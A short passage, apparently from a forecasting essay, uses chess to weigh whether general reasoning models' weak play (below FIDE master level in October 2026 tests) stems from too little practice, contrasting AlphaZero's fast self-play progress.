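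Chess partly supports the other forecaster. People have written about it for centuries and its rules determine the result of each game exactly, yet the general reasoning models tested in October 2026 played below the level of a typical FIDE master. AlphaZero passed every human player within hours of starting to practise. If one of those general models played chess against itself and quickly passed the grandmasters, its earlier weakness would have come from too little practice. If it improved only slowly, AlphaZero's speed would have depended on more than having an exact result at the end of each game.
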